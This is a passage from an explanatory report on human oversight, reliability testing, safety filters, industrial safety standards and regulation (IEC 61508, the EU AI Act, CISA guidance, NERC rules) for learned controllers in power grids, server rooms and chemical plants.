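The argument for keeping a person in charge is that the designers could not foresee every situation. An operator may know that a repair crew is working near a line, that a certain switch tends to stick, or that a storm is arriving ahead of the forecast, and this information may not be in the agent's data. An operator can also refuse a switching plan that depends too heavily on one wind forecast, such as the few disastrous plans that Fuxjäger and colleagues found.

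The classic argument against relying on operators to monitor automation and step in when needed is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave operators the remaining tasks, along with the job of watching the machine. Both are harder than the work the machine took over. To step in, operators need practised skills and a clear picture of what the plant is doing, which people get from running it themselves. Watching is a poor substitute, because even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Marot and colleagues build on this work in their account of the trust competition, describing operators who lose track of what the system is doing and, when forced to intervene, don't know what the problem is or where.

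If five teams of operators share the shifts in a control room, and together make switching decisions as often as the winning agent did in 2021, each team makes over 200 a year. If an agent takes over and needs human help once a year, each team makes one decision every five years on average, and it will be unusually difficult. If the agent improves until it needs help only once in ten years, most operators will never have practised on a real case. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the largest investment in training.

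Bainbridge argued mainly from factories and aircraft, and her essay doesn't measure how quickly grid operators lose their skills. An adviser whose suggestions need approval should also damage those skills less than full automation, because the operator still takes part in each decision. That benefit disappears if the operator approves suggestions out of habit. Marot and colleagues describe Baidu's winning agent as making seemingly superhuman moves, which an operator can't judge from experience. The operator can test such a move in a simulator, but the agent has already done that. If both use the same model, the operator's check won't reveal that model's errors, and it adds protection only where the operator knows something the agent does not.

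In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe how much people should trust an automated system. Too much trust leads people to rely on a system when they should not, and too little leads them to ignore one that works. The best-known part of their account is calibration, a match between trust and the system's actual ability. They add that trust should also change when that ability changes, which they call resolution.

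Suppose an assistant gives good advice 99 percent of the time when every line is in service and 70 percent of the time after a line has failed, and that a line is out a tenth of the time. Its advice is good about 96 percent of the time overall. An operator who always trusts it 96 percent is right on average, but trusts it far too much after a line has failed, when a mistake is most likely to cause a blackout. Reporting the average to the operator would make this overconfidence worse.

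A good alarm would tell the operator when to lower that trust, so the budget of warnings addresses the right problem. The 2021 agents were far from solving it. In three of the winner's eight failures, the alarm left at most ten minutes, which by the organisers' standard was too little for even a fresh and skilled operator. Better training would not help in those cases. Only automatic protection, or a grid that was already N−1 secure before the line failed, could help.

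Practice does help with slower failures. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impossible. On a grid, a team could practice manual control by choosing its own action before seeing the agent's suggestion, though this would require a few minutes and perhaps some extra redispatching. For simulator training, Grid2Op can replay the weeks in which agents failed, with a trainee taking over half an hour before the blackout. But as Bainbridge also pointed out, nobody can simulate the unforeseen faults that operators are there to handle.

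## What evidence would justify trust: test hours, safety standards and law

Control room staff will miss some of an automatic system's mistakes, so an operator needs evidence that a learned controller makes very few. The most direct evidence is a long period of operation without failure, and a short calculation gives the length required.

### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). A bad controller may pass a short test by luck, so engineers ask how high λ could be before that luck becomes implausible. The usual threshold is a probability of 5 percent:

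e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n hours without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n per hour with 95 percent confidence. This means a controller with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that.

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out, as *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains. A faulty program fails only on certain inputs, but those inputs arrive at random from the outside world. If each input has a small probability p of causing a failure and K inputs arrive an hour, the probability of surviving n hours is (1 − p)^(Kn), which is very close to e^(−pKn). The failure rate λ is therefore pK.

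The bound also assumes that the test conditions match those of later use, that nobody changes the controller during the test, and that somebody notices every failure. A trial in January and February can't meet the first condition for a plant that also runs in summer.

| Hours without an event | Example | Upper bound on events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | Direct control of the column at Yokkaichi | 31 |
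| 2,000 | Learned cooling in two commercial server rooms | 13 |
| 8,760 | One unit for a year | 3 |
| 150,000 | One unit for 17 years | 0.18 |

The last row shows the test time required for 99.999 percent availability if each outage lasts 30 minutes. The service may be down for 0.00001 of the time, so it may have at most 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 outages an hour. The required test time is therefore 3/0.00002 = 150,000 hours.

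In the first two rows, the event is a manual takeover (Yokkaichi) or a violation of a safety or operating limit (the server rooms), not an outage. If only one violation in 75 led to a half-hour outage, 13 violations a year would just meet the five-nines target. But the published trials don't give the actual fraction of violations that lead to outages, and an outage can also happen without a violation, for instance when a false alarm shuts down servers that weren't too hot.

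A controller is likely to pass the 17-year test only if it is much better than the target. One that exactly meets the target has a 5 percent chance of completing 150,000 hours without an outage, and one ten times better has a 74 percent chance. If a single outage occurs, the requirement rises to about 237,000 hours, or 27 years. The target also covers outages caused by power cuts, broken pumps and human error, so the controller can use only part of the permitted downtime. If its share is a tenth, the test takes 1.5 million hours.

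Running many units at once accumulates test hours faster. Seventeen similar plants could reach 150,000 hours in about a year, and a cloud company with 10,000 servers could reach that total in 15 hours, although its test would cover only one day's conditions.

### Where testing stops working

Aircraft designers face far stricter requirements. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000. They conclude that no practical test can establish a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour. The five-nines rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ an hour falls in the range they call moderate reliability, so their conclusion does not rule out showing it by testing. A 17-year test is impractical for one plant, but a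 group of plants could divide the hours among them.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the observer sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 2,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 2,000 is 50 percent, and the probability of a full year is 19 percent.

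Repairing faults as they appear brings smaller and smaller gains. In a command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first in testing, so each remaining fault rarely causes a failure and removing it makes little difference. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse this can make the program.

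### Adding a safety filter to the calculation

With a safety filter, an unsafe action reaches the plant only if the controller proposes it and the filter misses it. Suppose the controller makes about 13 unsafe proposals a year, the bound from 2,000 test hours, and the filter fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, about 0.0131 unsafe actions reach the plant each year, or one in about 76 years.

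The filter is also much easier to test than the controller, because engineers can send it unsafe proposals on purpose. The formula for test hours also applies to demands, which here are the unsafe proposals the filter has to catch. If it catches 3,000 out of 3,000, its failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. A computer might run those tests in an afternoon, while a plant whose controller makes 13 unsafe proposals a year would need about 230 years to produce as many. The test proposals have to resemble the unsafe ones the controller would make in operation, and the filter's replacement action has to keep the service running.

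The figure of 76 years holds only if the controller and the filter fail independently. They can fail together if they read the same temperature sensor. If that sensor sticks at 23 °C while the hall warms to 28 °C, the controller reduces the cooling because the hall seems cool, and the filter approves for the same reason. The table shows the effect if the filter misses every unsafe proposal that such a fault causes and one in 1,000 of the others.

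| Share of unsafe proposals caused by a shared sensor fault | Unsafe actions per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 76 years |
| 1% | 0.14 | 7 years |
| 10% | 1.3 | 9 months |
| All | 13 | 4 weeks |

A better filter hardly helps once there is a shared fault. In the second row, a filter that missed only one in 10,000 of the other proposals would lengthen the interval from 6.9 to 7.5 years. A second sensor would help far more, provided it doesn't share the first one's power supply, calibration or position.

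The controller and filter can also fail together even when they share no equipment. Littlewood and Strigini note that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1 percent of situations are hard, and the filter misses 9 percent of unsafe proposals in hard situations and one in 10,000 in the rest. Its average over all situations is still one in 1,000. But if half of the controller's unsafe proposals occur in hard situations, the filter misses about one in 22 of them overall, and an unsafe action reaches the plant every 20 months.

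Experiments confirm that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but researchers disagree about how much. A neural-network filter trained on the same records as the controller would probably improve reliability less than a filter based on a heat balance, because the filter and the controller would lack data on the same conditions.

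A normal test period can't show that the controller and the filter fail independently either. In an example adapted from Butler and Finelli, each fails once in 10,000 hours and both fail together once in 100,000. A one-year test would probably contain no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate one joint failure in 100 million hours, underestimating the true rate by a factor of a thousand.

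### Evidence that doesn't take years to collect

In shadow mode, a learned controller proposes actions but doesn't carry them out, so it can accumulate test hours without adding risk. If it runs for six months and makes no unsafe proposal, the 95% upper confidence bound is about six unsafe proposals a year. Someone has to judge each proposal, and the existing controller still runs the plant, so it determines which situations arise. If the learned controller would gradually move the plant towards its limits, shadow mode won't show how it behaves near them.

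Fault injection means causing faults deliberately, as Microsoft's researchers did on a test server, to see whether the protections work. It provides evidence about rare conditions, which engineers can combine with maintenance records. Suppose a plant loses a chiller twice a year, and the learned controller and its fallback keep the service running in all of 300 simulated losses. The probability that a loss causes an outage is then below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so chiller losses should cause at most 0.02 outages a year, well within the five-nines allowance of 0.18. The result holds only if the simulator is accurate, and it covers only the faults that engineers thought to inject.

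Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input that a model of the plant allows, including those no test has tried. Littlewood and Strigini object that the proof may contain a mistake and that the model may be wrong. They suggest estimating how often the model's assumptions fail and counting each such failure as a failure of the system. The shield for the water tank assumes that the valve never lets in more than 2 litres a second. If records from similar valves show that one exceeds this rate every 20 years, the operator should not claim that the shield fails less often than that. This is still progress, because the operator can learn more about a valve than about a neural network.

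Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal methods are practical only if engineers design the system with those methods in mind. A filter with a few simple rules is therefore much better suited to formal proof than the network it supervises.

Experience with similar plants can also count as evidence, but it helps less than vendors might hope. If a method has worked in all of five earlier projects and nobody had a prior opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 6/7, or 86 percent, that it will work in the sixth. The formula assumes the projects are similar, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A short test also adds little when prior confidence is strong. If an operator already treats a design as if it had run for 100,000 hours without failure, another 840 failure-free hours add less than 1 percent to the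 evidence.

Since evidence can only show that software is moderately reliable, Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing plants so that their safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry that prohibit assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

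### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on automatic equipment working correctly. Engineers first identify the plant's hazards and the safety functions that guard against them, such as an interlock that shuts a fuel valve. They then give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much it must reduce the risk. The last column below shows the result of applying the 3/n formula to the upper limit of each level.

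| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use | Probability of failure per demand, occasional use | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300 million |

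Because nobody can test software for 300 million hours, the standard relies mainly on recommended methods of design, review and testing, which become stricter at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, even while acknowledging that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way.

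The levels are based only on dangerous failures. If an interlock shuts the fuel valve when nothing is wrong, engineers class the failure as safe, even though it stops production. A plant can therefore meet the standard and still have poor availability.

The current edition dates from 2010 and gives little guidance on learned software. It mentions artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. In practice, engineers keep the learned controller outside the safety functions, as they did at Yokkaichi.

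The controller still affects safety under this arrangement because it influences how often the interlock has to act. The standard's limits for occasional use apply only if a safety function has to act no more than once a year. If a learned controller triggers an interlock 13 times a year, the interlock has to meet the stricter hourly limits for frequent or continuous use. Engineers therefore need to estimate how often the new controller will trigger the interlock, and may have to upgrade one that was adequate for the old controller.

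### Standards for learned software

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts artificial intelligence into three classes by how well existing safety methods apply to it. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology under existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. A shield with an explicit model would probably belong to Class I, while a large neural network might belong to Class II or III, depending on what its designers can show about it.

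TR 5469 also sorts systems by use. The most demanding category covers software that makes decisions within a safety function. Others cover software that can affect a safety function only indirectly, and software separated well enough to have no effect on one. A learned setpoint controller behind interlocks usually has an indirect effect, because its mistakes trigger the interlocks. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements.

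Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements, and the third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to it. One draft scope from BSI, Britain's standards body, applies IEC 61508 to Class I and, in combination with TS 22440, to Class II. BSI's draft of the software part also lists Class III. The difference matters for learned controllers because some deep networks may fall into Class III.

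Neither the third edition of IEC 61508 nor ISO/IEC TS 22440 was ready when the standards bodies last updated their listings. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a listing from Albania's standards body, shows that the software part entered its formal approval stage on 1 June 2026. The comment period for the part of TS 22440 that contains worked examples closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, a listing from Serbia's standards body.

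### Assurance cases and retraining

An assurance case is a written argument that a particular system is safe or reliable enough for a particular use. It consists of a main claim, the smaller claims it is divided into, and the evidence and assumptions behind each. Developers can use a checklist to show that they followed good practice, but in an assurance case they also have to explain why that practice makes failure unlikely.

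For a server hall, the main claim might be that the learned controller causes no more than 0.02 half-hour outages a year. The case could support this with four smaller claims:

- The controller makes no more than 13 unsafe proposals a year. The evidence is 2,000 hours of operation.
- The filter misses no more than one unsafe proposal in 1,000. The evidence is 3,000 injected proposals.
- The controller and the filter have no common cause of failure. The evidence is separate sensors and a review of the wiring, software and training data.
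- The fallback controller takes over in time. The evidence is regular tests on the plant, including on hot days.

Listing the claims this way makes the weakest one easy to find. A reviewer would probably start with the third, because if it is false, the outage rate can rise a hundredfold, and no test of reasonable length can rule that out.

Regular retraining weakens the case for trust because test hours count only for the version of the controller that was tested. BCOOLER's model was retrained every day. If each day's model counts as a new controller, it has at most 24 hours of experience, and the 3/n upper bound on its failure rate is at least 1,095 failures a year. Treating all the models as one controller gives a much lower bound, but it assumes retraining never introduces a fault.

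An operator could instead judge each new model by how earlier retrained models performed. If 45 in a row have performed well, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a 1 in 47 chance of being bad. At that rate, an operator who retrains daily would get about eight bad models a year.

Freezing the model would keep its test results valid, but the model would no longer keep up with changes in the plant. It is better to let the controller change and keep the filter, limits and fallback fixed, so that most of the safety argument depends on parts whose test results remain valid. Before use, each new model would have to pass the same simulated-fault tests and unit tests as the last, and the operator would keep the old version ready. Engineers also have to check that retraining hasn't increased the number of unsafe proposals, since the filter has some chance of missing each one.

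### What the EU AI Act covers

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes data centres, cloud services and public communications networks.

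The Act defines a "safety component" as a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A learned controller that sheds load to prevent a voltage collapse would probably qualify. An energy-saving controller for a server hall is harder to classify. Its failure could damage the servers, which are property. But the Act's introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres.

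On the narrower reading, a neural network that filters unsafe actions could be high-risk even though the learned controller it checks is not. A company could then avoid the duties for high-risk systems by leaving out the learned filter or replacing it with hand-written rules, since a rule-based filter may not count as artificial intelligence under the Act.

Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list. A learned controller in one may still be high-risk if it is a safety component of machinery or pressure equipment that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law.

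Under the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, document its design, record events automatically and make human oversight possible. The system has to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate. The operator has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. For infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. If a system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider has to report it within two days of learning of it.

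The Act also covers retraining. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe its retraining procedure and tests in advance, much as in an assurance case.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A controller already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly.

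The consultancy article *Understanding IEC 61508* (Gofore, 2025) notes that the standard is widely used but is not harmonised under any EU directive. Following it therefore doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance with EU law that following a harmonised standard would.

### Official guidance and North American grid rules

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. It then advises them to test a new system away from the live plant, move to more realistic equipment, and use it in production only after sufficient testing.

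The agencies' guidance on control is stricter. They advise operators to limit how far artificial intelligence actively controls the plant without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, log the system's decisions, and use other sensors to check its output. The agencies warn that staff may lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

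Several deployments don't fit this advice well. Google's 2018 cooling controller, for example, acted without a person approving each action. It also sent commands into the plant from the cloud, whereas CISA prefers designs that move data out of the plant without giving outside systems lasting access. Running the controller on a computer inside the plant would resolve the conflict over outside access. An operator could argue that fixed limits and an automatic fallback serve the same purpose as a person's approval, but the guidance includes no test for deciding when they do.

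CISA and its partners acknowledge that current technical standards for artificial intelligence mostly concern office and business computing, and that learned systems may not meet the safety standards for infrastructure. Their advice is voluntary.

The binding rules for North America's high-voltage grid come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and apply whatever software an operator uses. Certified staff must fill real-time operating positions in control rooms, and transmission operators must ensure that someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. A learned controller that coordinated load shedding across several substations would probably count as a remedial action scheme, an automatic system that responds to defined grid conditions. NERC requires the regional reliability coordinator to review these schemes before they go into service and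 after any functional modification. The coordinator has up to four months for each review, so if retraining counted as a functional modification, daily or even monthly retraining would be impossible.

### Whether the rules are too strict or too weak

Critics can argue that such rules keep out systems that would improve on current practice, and that new staff don't have to show 17 years of failure-free operation. If human error contributes to many outages, a learned controller with a moderate failure rate might reduce the number of outages, even if its owner can't prove that the rate is very low. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery. Human performance there is known to be "quite failure-prone", so a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk.

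Strict rules can also cause harm indirectly. If every new version needs months of review, operators will keep an outdated model in service or stay with fixed rules that waste energy. If a human must approve each action, the system cannot shed load within tenths of a second. In OE Digital's *DNV Calls for Stronger AI Assurance in Energy Grids*, the assurance company DNV reports that concerns about data quality, governance and model behaviour are slowing the adoption of AI systems beyond pilot projects. DNV recommends more assurance, a service it sells, but the delay it describes could equally support simpler rules.

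One can argue that the rules are too weak because none of them requires an operator to show a failure rate for a learned setpoint controller. The EU's duties may not cover an energy-saving controller, don't begin until December 2027, and leave the provider to assess itself. IEC 61508 doesn't count a needless shutdown as dangerous, and CISA's guidance is voluntary. POWER's *No Boots on Deck?* says there is no room for experimentation in the energy industry, yet a company can put a learned controller in charge of a cooling plant after a trial of a few months.

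Littlewood and Strigini objected to a comparable gap in aviation. The certification guidelines of the time set no numerical reliability requirement for software, because no method of estimating reliability was trustworthy enough. They relied instead on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. Supporters can reply that good practice prevents faults, even if nobody can calculate how many. That reply is stronger for aircraft software, which changes slowly and has a long record, than for a controller that retrains every night.

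The two complaints are partly about different problems. Human approval and lengthy reviews are burdensome for fast or frequently retrained controllers, but without published failure data it is hard to tell when those controls are unnecessary. Requiring operators to report hours of operation, filter interventions, handovers to the fallback controller and outages would add little work, since the control system already records most of this. Seventeen plants with similar controllers could then pool a year of records to get about 150,000 hours, which would take one plant 17 years to collect.
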